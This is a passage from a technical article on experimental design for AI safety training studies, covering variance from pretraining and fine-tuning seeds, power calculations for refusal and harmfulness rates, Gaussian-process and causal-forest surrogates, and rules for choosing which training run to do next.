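The sum above assumes that B shifts both arms equally. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In its experiments, one partly trained model was split into branches, each branch was pretrained further on a different 500 million tokens (about 1% of the total), and all the branches were then fine-tuned identically. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, refusal behaviour was similar across branches after the first stage of fine-tuning but differed after the whole process, so the effect of the later stage depended on the base model. If that is common, τ depends on the individual pretraining run as well as the context,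 and an experiment on one base model measures the effect only for that model.

### Fine-tuning seeds and sampled responses

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and earlier studies disagreed about whether longer training makes this worse. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how much such results depend on chance. They fine-tuned two small models on two general-purpose instruction data sets, with five seeds for each combination, and gave every model 440 unsafe instructions. They measured harmfulness as the share of these instructions that a model carried out.

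Harmfulness varied most for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes through one data set, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so this range of 9 percentage points suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. Sampling one response to each of 440 prompts contributes a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and subtracting the variances leaves a little over 3 points for the fine-tuning seed. This is probably higher than the typical figure because it comes from the widest of many ranges, but it is of the same order as the 2.1 points that Chang and colleagues found.

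Fine-tuning still raised harmfulness substantially in every combination of model and data. The effect of sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, was smaller. Llama models were more harmful on average at a higher temperature, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model could have concluded the opposite.

A single model's responses to the same harmful prompt can vary in safety. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five sampling seeds, which affect the choice of tokens but not training. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all get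 the same label. For one of the models, a single response matched the majority label for 92.5% of prompts.

But flips in opposite directions cancel in an average. Even if a quarter of the 876 prompts were coin tosses between refusal and compliance, which is worse than what Larsen observed, one response per prompt would give a refusal rate with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.25/876), or about 0.8 points. In the 150-model experiment, cutting the responses per prompt from 20 to one would raise the sampling noise from 0.15 to about 0.7 points, still well below the noise from fine-tuning or pretraining. Sampling matters much more for finding out whether a model will ever answer one particular request.

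Some of the flips come from the judge. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most probable token, labels changed for 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen found that the judge gave different labels to responses that were identical character for character in 0.4% of pairs for a Llama model and 3.6% for a Qwen model. This part of J does average out over many responses.

### Which repeats reduce the noise

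When the intervention is in the pretraining data, the variance shares show that repeating only the fine-tuning does little to reduce the noise in a recipe's mean. It does take much less compute than repeating the pretraining too. In the 150-model experiment, fine-tuning took about 30 GPU-hours per model, and pretraining a base model took about 745. The table uses the formula above to calculate the noise in one recipe's mean, taking the total variance between models as 1.

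| Design for one recipe | Fine-tuned models | Noise variance | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run, one seed | 1 | 0.32 + 0.19 = 0.51 | 3.4 |
| One pretraining run, six seeds | 6 | 0.32 + 0.19/6 = 0.35 | 2.9 |
| Three pretraining runs, two seeds each | 6 | 0.32/3 + 0.19/6 = 0.14 | 1.8 |
| Six pretraining runs, one seed each | 6 | 0.51/6 = 0.09 | 1.4 |

Adding five seeds on the same base model removes less than a third of the noise variance, while spreading the same six fine-tuned models over three pretraining runs removes almost three quarters. More seeds could never bring the figure for a single base model below 0.32. Given the interval for the pretraining run's share, that floor could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.59. Chang and colleagues calculate that a standard error of one point would take 12 pretraining runs with one seed each, and that with fewer than eight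 pretraining runs no number of seeds would be enough.

With one model per recipe, the difference between two recipes has a standard error of about 4.9 points (√2 × 3.44). Two recipes drawn at random from the 25 also typically differ by about 4.9 points (√2 × 3.5), so the noise is about as large as the effects. Given these estimates, 3 points is a plausible guess for how much repeated runs in *Alignment Pretraining* would differ, although its models were almost seven times as large and it measured choices between two options.

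Comparisons of fine-tuning interventions are less noisy when both arms share a base model, because B then cancels, provided it is the same in both. The remaining noise in each arm is the 2.1 points from the seed.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on the ratio of the noise to the effect. Let σ be the standard deviation between independent runs of one configuration and δ the true effect. With n runs in each arm, the difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A test at the 5% level detects an effect when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of that, known as 80% power, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 in all. Setting δ = 2.8 σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

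n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 (σ/δ)².

In an invented example, runs differ by a standard deviation of 5 points and a filter lowers harmful responses by 5 points. The effect equals one standard deviation, so the experiment needs about 16 runs per arm, or 17 if the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs. If every run included pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model at the $35,000 that *Alignment Pretraining* assumes, the 32 runs across both arms would cost about $1.1 million.

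The next table gives the runs per arm for other effects. The first column of results keeps the invented 5 points, and the other two use the estimates from the 150 models.

| True effect (points) | Invented example, σ = 5 | New pretraining run each time, σ = 3.4 | New seed on one base model, σ = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 99 | 47 | 18 |

The smallest entries are too low, because one or two runs per arm give almost no information about σ. For the other entries, halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed.

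Three seeds are more common, as in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026). In the invented example, three runs per arm would detect the 5-point effect only about 23% of the time. The estimate would have to exceed 8 points to be statistically significant, so every significant result in the right direction would exaggerate the effect by at least 60%.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, used a single seed to train an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse requests for political manipulation. Refusals of such requests rose from 9% to 85%, and no plausible seed effect is that large. In a later comparison, they added harmless political questions to the training data, and needless refusals fell from 33% to 4%, which also looks too large to be a seed effect. To judge how much the extra data reduced safety, a developer would look at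 refusals of the matching harmful prompts, which fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 3 points, so this fall of 4.2 points could well be chance.

Some effects are large. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in their fine-tuning data with the same number from other public sources. The non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25% for the three base models of one recipe, and by 16 and 14 percentage points for two other recipes. Half a dozen runs are plenty to show that the new examples helped, but many more would be needed to measure how much the benefit differs between recipes.

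*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) includes a real calculation of this kind, for accuracy instead of safety. In its experiments, which fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, accuracy varied more between three runs that differed only in their seed than it had with any change of data or recipe. That overturned five conclusions already in the draft. The paper estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per arm, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. At 80% power and the 5% level, those figures imply a standard deviation of a little over 5 points, close to the invented example. The standard deviation for one outcome is a poor guide to another's, even in the same models. The same three runs all reasoned in Greek every time, but their share of responses with no final answer ranged from 3% to 41%.

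The calculation also depends on a good estimate of σ. With three runs, the 95% interval for σ extends from about half the estimate to six times it. Because n depends on σ², the required number of runs could be anywhere from a quarter of the calculated number to 40 times it. Pooling runs across recipes narrows the interval, but it assumes that runs vary equally in every recipe. The 150-model experiment has only three pretraining runs per recipe, but pooling its 25 recipes gives a standard error for a single model of 3.44 points, with an interval of 2.96 to 3.88.

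The 16 runs in each arm can be spread across contexts when estimating an average effect. If the target population consists of 16 equally weighted contexts, one run per arm in each context gives the average effect a standard error of 5 × √(2/16), or about 1.8 points. This is the same standard error as with 16 runs per arm in a single context, but the estimate covers the whole population. However, each context then has only one filtered and one unfiltered run, and their difference has a standard error of about 7 points. Without replicates or an outside estimate of σ, an analyst cannot tell whether the filter works better in some contexts than in others or the runs differ by chance.

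## How can a statistical model predict runs that have not been made?

When a target population contains more contexts than a developer can test, the surrogate model has to predict the missing results and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which does this by assuming that similar configurations give similar outcomes. If 20% of responses from a filtered model with 1 billion parameters are harmful, the rate is probably close to 20% at 1.2 billion parameters too, but the result is a much weaker guide to the rate at 70 billion.

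### From similarity to predictions

Let z stand for a configuration, meaning a context x together with a choice of intervention a, and let f(z) be its expected outcome over repeated runs. Each run measures f(z) with an error:

y = f(z) + ε, where ε has mean zero and variance σ².

For now, ε combines all the errors from pretraining, fine-tuning, sampling and judging. A Gaussian process treats the unknown values of f as jointly normal. Before any runs, each f(z) has the same mean m₀, and a function called the kernel, k(z, z′), gives the covariance between f(z) and f(z′). A common kernel for one numerical feature u is

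k(u, u′) = s² exp(−(u − u′)² / 2ℓ²).

Here s² is the prior variance, which sets how far outcomes typically lie from m₀, and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which outcomes stay similar. For model size, a sensible u is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters. With ℓ = 1, the outcomes of two models whose sizes differ tenfold have a correlation of exp(−½), or about 0.61. For a thousandfold difference, the correlation is about 0.01.

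After n runs, the standard rules for normal distributions give a posterior mean m(z) and variance v(z) for any configuration. Song and colleagues use these formulas in ACE:

m(z) = m₀ + kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m₀)

v(z) = k(z, z) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

In these formulas, y is the list of n observed outcomes, K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between every pair of runs, and k is the list of kernel values between z and each run. I is the identity matrix, so σ²I adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K. Similar runs move the mean from m₀ towards their results and reduce the variance from its prior value.

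Suppose m₀ is 25%, s is 10 points and σ is 5 points, and the only run so far produced a 1-billion-parameter model that gave harmful responses 35% of the time.

| Model size (parameters) | Correlation with the observed run | Predicted rate | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 33.0% | 4.5 |
| 10 billion | 0.61 | 29.9% | 8.4 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.01 | 25.1% | 10.0 |

Even at 1 billion parameters, the prediction is 33% rather than the observed 35%, because part of the excess over 25% is probably noise. At 1,000 billion parameters, the run has almost no influence on the prediction.

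The outcomes y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the one for the variance. Before anyone trains the model, an analyst can therefore calculate how much a planned run would reduce the uncertainty, and acquisition rules depend on this calculation. This holds only when s, ℓ and σ are fixed, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them from the same runs, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed outcomes most probable.

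### Combining features and categories

A configuration has several features, and the usual way to combine them is to multiply one kernel per feature:

k(z, z′) = s² × k_intervention × k_size × k_data × k_base

Each factor is a correlation, so two configurations count as similar only if they are similar in every respect. If the correlations are 0.8 for the intervention, 0.61 for size, 0.9 for the data and 1 for the base model, their product is 0.44. The data factor can itself be a product over numerical features, such as the share of code in the mix. Each feature has its own length scale, and a feature with a very long length scale has little effect on the correlation.

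The product makes two runs uninformative about each other if they differ greatly in one feature, even if that feature only shifts all outcomes by a constant. This is a drawback when runs are scarce. Adding a term that ignores the feature fixes it. For example, an extra term containing only k_size lets runs with any data recipe help estimate a common trend in size.

Categories such as the base model have no natural distances. Numbering four base models from 1 to 4 would imply that the first resembles the second more than the fourth. A statistical model can instead use a matrix of correlations with one row and one column per category. *Estimating Causal Effects using a Multi-task Deep Ensemble* (2023) gives the general form, a multi-task Gaussian process with any number of related outputs. Four base models have six pairwise correlations, which is a lot to estimate from a few dozen runs. Using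 one correlation for all pairs is simpler and also allows predictions for a base model nobody has tried, which would have no row in a matrix of separately estimated correlations.

### From predictions to the average effect

Let w be the list of weights for the contexts in the target population, f₁ the list of expected outcomes in those contexts with the intervention, and f₀ the list without it. The average effect is then

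τ = wᵀ(f₁ − f₀),

so its estimate is wᵀ(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are now the lists of posterior means for the two arms. This is a weighted sum of predictions, some for configurations with runs and some for configurations without.

A weighted sum of jointly normal quantities is itself normal. Let S₁₁ and S₀₀ be the posterior covariance matrices of f₁ and f₀, and S₁₀ the matrix of covariances between them. The difference f₁ − f₀ has covariance matrix S₁₁ + S₀₀ − S₁₀ − S₁₀ᵀ. Since wᵀS₁₀w is a single number, it equals wᵀS₁₀ᵀw, and the posterior variance of the average effect is

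Var(τ) = wᵀ(S₁₁ + S₀₀ − 2S₁₀)w.

Errors that the arms share cancel through S₁₀, but positive covariances within an arm add to the uncertainty. If every prediction for large filtered models depends on the same run, those predictions will all share that run's error, and averaging over many such contexts won't reduce it.

### One surrogate or two

ACE fits a separate Gaussian process to each arm, so S₁₀ is zero. A joint surrogate treats the arms as correlated, so a run in one arm also informs predictions for the other. The example below uses three results from the invented filter experiment: 30% harmful responses for the small unfiltered model, 20% for the small filtered one and 18% for the large unfiltered one. Nobody has trained the large filtered model. The prior and noise are as before. The correlation is 0.6 between the two sizes and, in the joint surrogate, 0.8 between the arms.

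| Effect of the filter (points) | Separate: estimate (standard deviation) | Joint: estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | −6.8 (6.2) | −3.9 (4.7) |
| Large model | +2.2 (9.5) | −1.2 (5.5) |
| Average with equal weights | −2.3 (6.3) | −2.5 (4.4) |

For the average, the variance formula gives 28.8 + 10.8 − 0 = 39.6 with separate surrogates and 18.2 + 9.8 − 2 × 4.4 = 19.2 with the joint surrogate.

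In the original example the true effect on the large model was +4, so the separate surrogates seem to do better there, but only by luck. With only one filtered run, their prediction for the large filtered model falls back towards the prior mean of 25%, which happens to be above 18%. With a prior mean of 15%, the separate surrogates would give an effect of −1.7 from the same three results, while the joint estimate would move only from −1.2 to −2.0. However, the joint surrogate's smaller standard deviations come largely from the assumed correlation of 0.8, and if the filter has large effects, that assumption pulls the estimates too close to zero.

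Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017), in *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference*, object to separate models because of the prior they imply for the effect. If two functions have independent Gaussian process priors, their difference has twice the prior variance of either. In the example, the filter's effect in one context has a prior standard deviation of 14 points under separate priors, against 6.3 points under the joint prior. A developer usually knows little in advance about a model's rate of harmful responses but would be surprised if a mild filter changed it by 28 points, and separate priors cannot express both beliefs.

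Song and colleagues model the arms separately so that each can have its own smoothness, since filtered models might, for instance, vary less with size. A joint surrogate can also allow this. In *Bayesian Inference of Individualized Treatment Effects using Multi-task Gaussian Processes*, Alaa and van der Schaar (2017) add two kernels with different length scales, each multiplied by its own 2 × 2 matrix. The matrices set the variances of the arms and the covariance between them. This approach has more quantities to estimate. With five numerical features, their kernel has 18 adjustable values, including a noise variance for each arm, compared with 14 for two separate surrogates and eight for one product kernel with a single correlation between the arms. With 30 runs, the product kernel is the most realistic choice.

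Sharing information between arms matters most when one arm has far fewer units than the other. *Estimating Individual Treatment Effects using Non-Parametric Regression Models* (2020), a review, recommends joint estimation in that case, because the estimate for the smaller arm can draw on data from the larger. Developers are normally in this position, with many ordinary runs and only a few that use a new filter. *Causal-ICM* (2024) uses the same approach to link a small clinical trial with a large observational study, so that the study helps to predict outcomes for patients unlike those in the trial. Assigned runs could take the role of the trial and an archive of logged runs that of the observational study, although any confounding in the archive could then bias the estimate.

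### Averaging over contexts that nobody has listed

The weighted sum assumes a list of contexts with known weights, but sometimes the weights depend on another feature. For example, a developer might want the average effect among 7-billion-parameter models, over the data recipes typical of that size, when the archive has only a few models of exactly that size.

One way is to estimate the distribution of recipes at each size, draw samples from it and average the surrogate's predictions over them. This is difficult when recipes have many features. *ActiveCQ* (Gao and Sejdinovic, 2025) avoids estimating the distribution by using conditional mean embeddings. An embedding gives every recorded context a weight according to how closely its size matches the target size. The average effect is then the weighted sum of the predicted effects for those contexts' recipes at the target size. If the target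 is 7 billion parameters, models with 6 or 8 billion would get large weights and a 100-million-parameter model almost none. The weights are (K_s + λI)⁻¹k_s, where K_s holds the kernel values between the sizes of all recorded contexts, k_s holds those between each recorded size and the target size, and λ is a small constant that keeps the weights stable.

The weights depend only on the features of the recorded models, not on their safety scores, so improving the weights requires no training runs. In simulations of effects within subgroups, embeddings gave consistently smaller errors than sampling from an estimated distribution. However, Gao and Sejdinovic leave out the uncertainty in the embedding itself, so the stated variance is somewhat too small. They also study only observational data, where the analyst chooses whose outcome to measure but cannot assign the treatment. A developer who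 has already written down a target population with weights gains nothing from embeddings.

### Causal forests

Gaussian processes expect outcomes to change gradually. Bayesian causal forests, the method of Hahn and colleagues, use decision trees instead. A tree splits the contexts by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model has more than 1 billion parameters, and predicts a constant within each group. The forest adds up many small trees, and it models the outcome as

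E[Y] = μ(x) + τ(x)a,

with one forest for the outcome without the intervention, μ, and another for the effect, τ. The prior on μ is loose, with 200 trees that each have a 95% chance of making at least one split. The prior on τ is much tighter, with 50 trees and a 25% chance. A tree with no split adds the same amount in every context, so the model starts from the presumption that the effect is nearly constant and gives this up only if the data demand it.

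Hahn and colleagues compared several tree models on simulated data sets of 250 units. In a nonlinear version where the true effect was 3 for every unit, the root mean square error of the estimated average effect was 0.26 for the causal forest, 0.84 for a single forest that treated the intervention as one more feature, and 1.48 for separate forests fitted to the treated and control units. The 95% intervals from the separate forests contained the true effect only 3.5% of the time.

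The case against separate models is weaker for designed experiments than these figures suggest. In the simulations, units with higher expected outcomes were more likely to get the treatment, which creates bias. The causal forest includes an estimate of each unit's probability of treatment to correct for this. Assigning the intervention by coin toss removes much of the bias.

Trees fit sudden jumps and interactions well but extrapolate poorly. Beyond the last split on model size, every larger model gets the same prediction. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) mentions a variant that makes the effect smooth along one chosen feature, and model size would be an obvious choice.

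A forest has no formula for the variance of the average effect, so software draws a few thousand plausible versions of μ and τ, and the analyst computes Σ w(x) τ(x) for each and measures the spread of the results. *Causal-EPIG* (Gao, Fawkes and Sejdinovic, 2025) uses causal forests and Gaussian processes interchangeably in this way, and cautions that either model's uncertainty estimates may be unreliable when there is little data. Since most training experiments have far fewer than 250 runs, a Gaussian process with a simple kernel is usually the safer default.

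### Adapting the model to safety scores

A safety score is a share of responses, and the models above ignore some of what follows from that. A Gaussian process can predict that −3% of responses will be harmful. It also assumes that every run is equally noisy and that all errors are independent. The following model relaxes all three assumptions. If h of a model's N responses are harmful,

h ~ Binomial(N, p), with log(p / (1 − p)) = g(z) + b + e.

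The left-hand side of the second equation is the logit of p, which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. The Gaussian process now describes g. The terms b and e are the logit-scale versions of the earlier errors B and F. Models from the same pretraining run share b, while e is specific to each fine-tuned model.

If an effect is constant on the logit scale, its size in percentage points depends on the starting rate. Lowering the logit by 0.5 reduces a rate of 50% to 38%, but a rate of 5% only to 3%. The analyst therefore has to convert each prediction back to a rate before subtracting and averaging. The result is no longer a weighted sum of normal quantities, so the variance formula doesn't apply. Instead, the analyst uses simulation, drawing many plausible sets of g, b and e, computing the average effect for each and looking at the spread.

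For moderate rates, the choice between a binomial and a normal model may matter little. *Slamming the sham* (2019) fits both to counts from paired treated and control groups in a brain-stimulation experiment. The binomial model led to largely the same conclusions as the normal one, with slightly higher uncertainty. The choice matters more for rates near zero, such as the share of misaligned answers in some fine-tuning experiments.

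The binomial distribution alone would greatly understate the uncertainty, because it covers only the sampling of responses, which added very little to the differences between models in the 150-model experiment. The terms b and e account for the rest of those differences. The beta-binomial distribution, which lets the underlying rate vary, is another option. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies it to repeated evaluations of a single system.

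Noise also differs between configurations. López-Ávila and colleagues compared two seeds for each of three matched recipes and found that the largest difference was 2.3 points for unsafe responses but 8 points for needless refusals on one test. Stability also varied between recipes. In the Gaussian process, the analyst can replace σ²I with a matrix that has a different variance for each run. With a prior variance of 100, a run with a noise variance of 4 moves the prediction for its own configuration 96% of the way to the observed result, while a noise variance of 64 reduces this to 61%. Two seeds per recipe are too few to estimate a variance for each, so the analyst has to model the noise too, perhaps with one variance per arm. The logit scale already captures part of the pattern, because the same logit noise that produces 3.5 points of noise at a rate of 50% produces only 0.7 points at 5%.

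Leaving out b makes repeated fine-tuning look far more informative than it is. With the noise found in the 150 models, ten fine-tuned copies of one base model estimate the recipe's mean with a standard error of 2.8 points, but a surrogate that treats them as independent would put the standard error at 1.1 points. Including b also lets the surrogate cancel the shared error when both arms use the same base model. Whether b counts as noise depends on the target population. It is noise for a developer who will pretrain again, but it is part of the outcome to predict for one who will release a model built on this base model.

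Statisticians call models with such shared terms hierarchical. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for fitting them to AI evaluations. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* finds that methods that ignore the grouping can make AI models appear to differ when they don't. The US standards agency NIST compared a related class of statistical models with simpler averages. It found that the two gave similar estimates and that the statistical models measured uncertainty more efficiently, provided that their extra assumptions held.

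### How predictable are real training runs?

These predictions depend on whether similar runs have similar outcomes. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test of how well training runs can be forecast. They collected 682 public runs and showed each forecaster the first 20% of a run's curve. They also gave the language models among the forecasters the run's settings, description and code. Each forecaster then predicted the rest of the curve. The skill score is 0 for repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast.

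The best language model had a skill score of 0.66 on the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, and the best curve-fitting method, which used only the numbers, scored 0.62. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method 0.13. No method reliably flagged runs that were going to fail. Shortly before a failure, the best language models rated the failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of the failures.

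A language model predicted loss curves with 39% less error when it was given the full curves of the three most similar past runs from a database of 1,726. With a database of 17 runs, the gain was about 10% and could have been zero. The larger database helped more because it contained closer matches, as the similarity assumption implies. A predictor trained on past runs scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same sweep (a set of runs that vary a few settings), but only 0.28 without them. Filling gaps within a planned set of runs therefore seems much easier than predicting a new kind of run.

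These forecasts were of training curves rather than safety outcomes, and they covered runs already under way, whereas a surrogate must predict runs that nobody has begun. In a separate sweep of 72 small runs, Zhao and colleagues asked a language model to predict how a code change that had not yet taken effect would change the loss. It predicted an increase of 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116. Loss is unusually repeatable, however. In one of their sweeps, the final losses of runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of 0.006, so an effect of that size is about 19 times the noise. In the 150-model safety experiment, the typical effect of the data recipes was only about as large as the noise.

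## How does an active method choose the next run?

An active method scores each candidate run with a formula called an acquisition rule. When the goal is to measure an average effect, the natural score is how much the run would reduce the posterior variance of that effect.

### The value of one run

For a new run of configuration z, the surrogate predicts the outcome y with mean m(z) and variance v(z) + σ², where v(z) is the uncertainty about the expected outcome f(z) and σ² is the noise variance of a single run. Let c(z) be the posterior covariance between f(z) and the average effect τ. The noise of a new run is unrelated to τ, so c(z) is also the covariance between y and τ.

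Because y and τ are jointly normal, the result moves the estimate of τ in proportion to how surprising it is:

new estimate = old estimate + [c(z) / (v(z) + σ²)] × (y − m(z)).

The fraction is the slope in a regression of τ on y. The variance of τ falls by the part of it that y explains, which is the squared slope times the variance of y:

r(z) = c(z)² / (v(z) + σ²).

The method trains the candidate with the largest r(z). The covariances c(z) come from the matrices in the variance formula for the average effect. For a run with the intervention in context j, c(z) is entry j of (S₁₁ − S₁₀)w, and for a run without it, entry j of (S₁₀ᵀ − S₀₀)w. A run therefore has a high r(z) if its result would shift the predictions for heavily weighted contexts.

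An invented example shows the rule at work. Suppose a laboratory has made so many ordinary runs that it knows the outcomes without a filter, and only the filtered arm is uncertain. The target population has two contexts, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The filtered outcome in each has a prior variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The variance of the average effect is then

0.8² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.84.

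The covariance between a context's effect and the average effect is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 for context one and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 for context two. With a noise variance of 0.25, a run in context one would reduce the variance of the average effect by 0.9²/1.25 = 0.648, and a run in context two would reduce it by 0.6²/1.25 = 0.288. The method therefore chooses context one for the first run, which leaves a variance of 0.192.

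That run also changes the scores. Context one now has a variance of 0.2, context two has 0.8, and their covariance is 0.1. Repeating context one would gain 0.18²/0.45 = 0.072, and a first run in context two would gain 0.24²/1.05 = 0.055. The method therefore repeats context one in the second run, even though the outcome in context two has four times the variance, and moves to context two in the third.

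With a noise variance of 0.05, the method chooses context two for the second run instead. The first run measures context one so well that repeating it would gain only 0.019, compared with 0.036 for context two.

### Why the noise belongs in the formula

Song and colleagues' ACE gives the rule as c(z)²/v(z), without σ², because it assumes that the experimenter observes the expected outcome f(z) itself rather than one noisy result. Omitting σ² can change the ranking of candidates unless v(z) and the noise are the same for all of them, as at the first step of the example.

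Leaving out the noise inflates a candidate's score by a factor of 1 + σ²/v(z). The factor is largest for configurations the developers have already run, because v(z) is small there. After n runs of one configuration, it is roughly n + 1. In the example with a noise variance of 0.1, the true gains at the second step are 0.035 for repeating context one and 0.042 for context two. The formula without noise gives 0.074 and 0.047, so it selects repeating context one.

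Developers can repeat any configuration, so they need the noise term to judge when a repeat is worthwhile. *ABC3* (Cha and Lee, 2024), a related method for randomised experiments, includes this term.

### Which arm gets the next run

If neither arm is known, the method uses the same formula to choose which one to run next. In the invented filter experiment, the laboratory had trained a small unfiltered model, a small filtered one and a large unfiltered one, and the two sizes counted equally in the average effect. The table shows how much each possible fourth run would reduce the variance of the average effect, in squared percentage points.

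| Fourth run | Separate surrogates (variance now 39.6) | Joint surrogate (variance now 19.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Large filtered model | 18.0 | 5.1 |
| Small filtered model again | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Small unfiltered model again | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Large unfiltered model again | 2.7 | 0.2 |

Both surrogates select the large filtered model, the only configuration that has not been run. Running it would lower the standard deviation from 6.3 to 4.6 points with separate surrogates and from 4.4 to 3.7 points with the joint one.

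They disagree about training another large unfiltered model. In the joint surrogate, its result would move the predictions for the large unfiltered and large filtered models in the same direction and by similar amounts, so the predicted difference between them would change little. The run would provide a lot of information about how often large models give harmful responses but almost none about the filter's effect. This conclusion depends on the assumed correlation of 0.8 between the arms.

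The target therefore has to be the difference between the arms. In ActiveCQ, Gao and Sejdinovic use "average treatment effect" to mean the mean outcome under a single treatment. If a developer applied their variance criterion to each arm's mean and added the reductions, another large unfiltered model and another small filtered one would both score 3.8. Applying the criterion to the difference gives the values in the table.

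### Other scoring rules

The simplest alternative is to run the configuration with the largest v(z). Song and colleagues use this as a baseline and call it "ALC", but its usual name is active learning MacKay, or ALM, which Gramacy's textbook chapter *Model-based Design for GPs* (2020) uses. In that chapter, ALC stands for active learning Cohn, which picks the point that most reduces the variance averaged over a region. The rule that Song and colleagues propose is thus closer to the usual ALC than their baseline is.

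Choosing the run with the most uncertain outcome ignores the target population. In the two-context example, this rule would choose context two for the second run at any of the noise levels above, even if context two had no weight. Gramacy shows that the rule also places many points on the boundary of the design space, where uncertainty is high because there are no data on the far side. Boundary points are the least useful for predicting outcomes elsewhere. For training runs, the boundary includes the largest models, which cost the most to train.

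Cha and Lee use the averaging idea, but they want to estimate the effect in every context. They minimise the weighted average of Var(τ(x)), whereas the rule for the average effect minimises the variance of the weighted average. The denominator is the same, but the numerator becomes Σ w(x) Cov(τ(x), f(z))², which averages the squared covariances instead of squaring their average. In the example with a noise variance of 0.25, their rule chooses context two for the second run. A developer who wants only the average effect can leave the effect in context two with a variance of 0.8, because that context has a weight of 0.2, but this is too uncertain for a developer who wants to know both effects.

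Other methods score a run by its information gain, the expected reduction in entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, and for a normal quantity it is half the logarithm of the variance plus a constant. For a single average effect, the information gain is therefore

½ log[Var(τ) / (Var(τ) − r(z))].

Var(τ) is the same for every candidate, so this expression increases whenever r(z) does, and the two criteria rank single runs identically. In the example, the first run would provide 0.74 nats of information in context one and 0.21 in context two, so context one ranks first, as it does by r(z) (0.648 against 0.288).

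Total variance reduction and information gain can select different runs when there are several targets, such as a separate average effect for each of a developer's products. Gao and Sejdinovic derive both criteria for this case. Total variance reduction minimises the sum of the targets' variances. Information gain minimises the determinant of their covariance matrix, which for uncorrelated targets is the product of the variances. Suppose two uncorrelated effects have variances of 100 and 1. One run would cut the first variance to 80, and another would cut the second to 0.5. Total variance reduction selects the first run because it removes 20 units of variance instead of half a unit. Information gain selects the second because it would halve the determinant, while the first would lower it by a fifth. Total variance reduction is normally the better choice for a developer who cares about errors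 in percentage points.

Gao and colleagues propose two information criteria in Causal-EPIG. The τ criterion measures how much a result would reveal about the effect in a context, and the μ criterion measures how much it would reveal about the pair of potential outcomes there. The μ criterion uses part of the budget to learn the baseline, which does not help if the baseline cancels in the difference. Gao and colleagues expect the μ criterion to be more robust when the surrogate models the outcomes, as a Gaussian process does, and the τ criterion to suit surrogates that model the effect directly, such as causal forests.

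Both versions calculate the information for each context separately and then average it. Gao and colleagues chose this shortcut to save computation, and acknowledge that a joint calculation would also use the correlations between contexts. The shortcut suits their goal of learning the effect in every context, but not the goal of learning a single average. For normally distributed quantities, the information about one effect is −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the effect's correlation with the new result. This depends only on the proportional reduction in variance, so halving a variance of 0.2 counts as much as halving one of 0.8 in a context of equal weight.

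The table shows what each rule would do with the second run in the two-context example. The first number in brackets is the score for repeating context one, and the second is the score for context two.

| Rule | Noise variance 0.25 | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance reduction for the average effect | One (0.072, 0.055) | Two (0.035, 0.042) | Two (0.019, 0.036) |
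| The same without the noise term | One (0.162, 0.072) | One (0.074, 0.047) | Tie (0.039, 0.039) |
| Most uncertain outcome | Two (0.20, 0.80) | Two (0.09, 0.77) | Two (0.05, 0.76) |
| Average variance of the separate effects | Two (0.076, 0.130) | Two (0.037, 0.139) | Two (0.020, 0.144) |
| Average information about the separate effects | One (0.238, 0.163) | One (0.260, 0.227) | Two (0.268, 0.285) |

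Scores can be compared only within a row because the rules use different units. The rules in the last two rows are meant for a different question from the first, and their choices are reasonable for that question. A developer who wanted the average effect but took a rule from a paper about individual effects would be making a mistake by following those choices.

### Several runs at once

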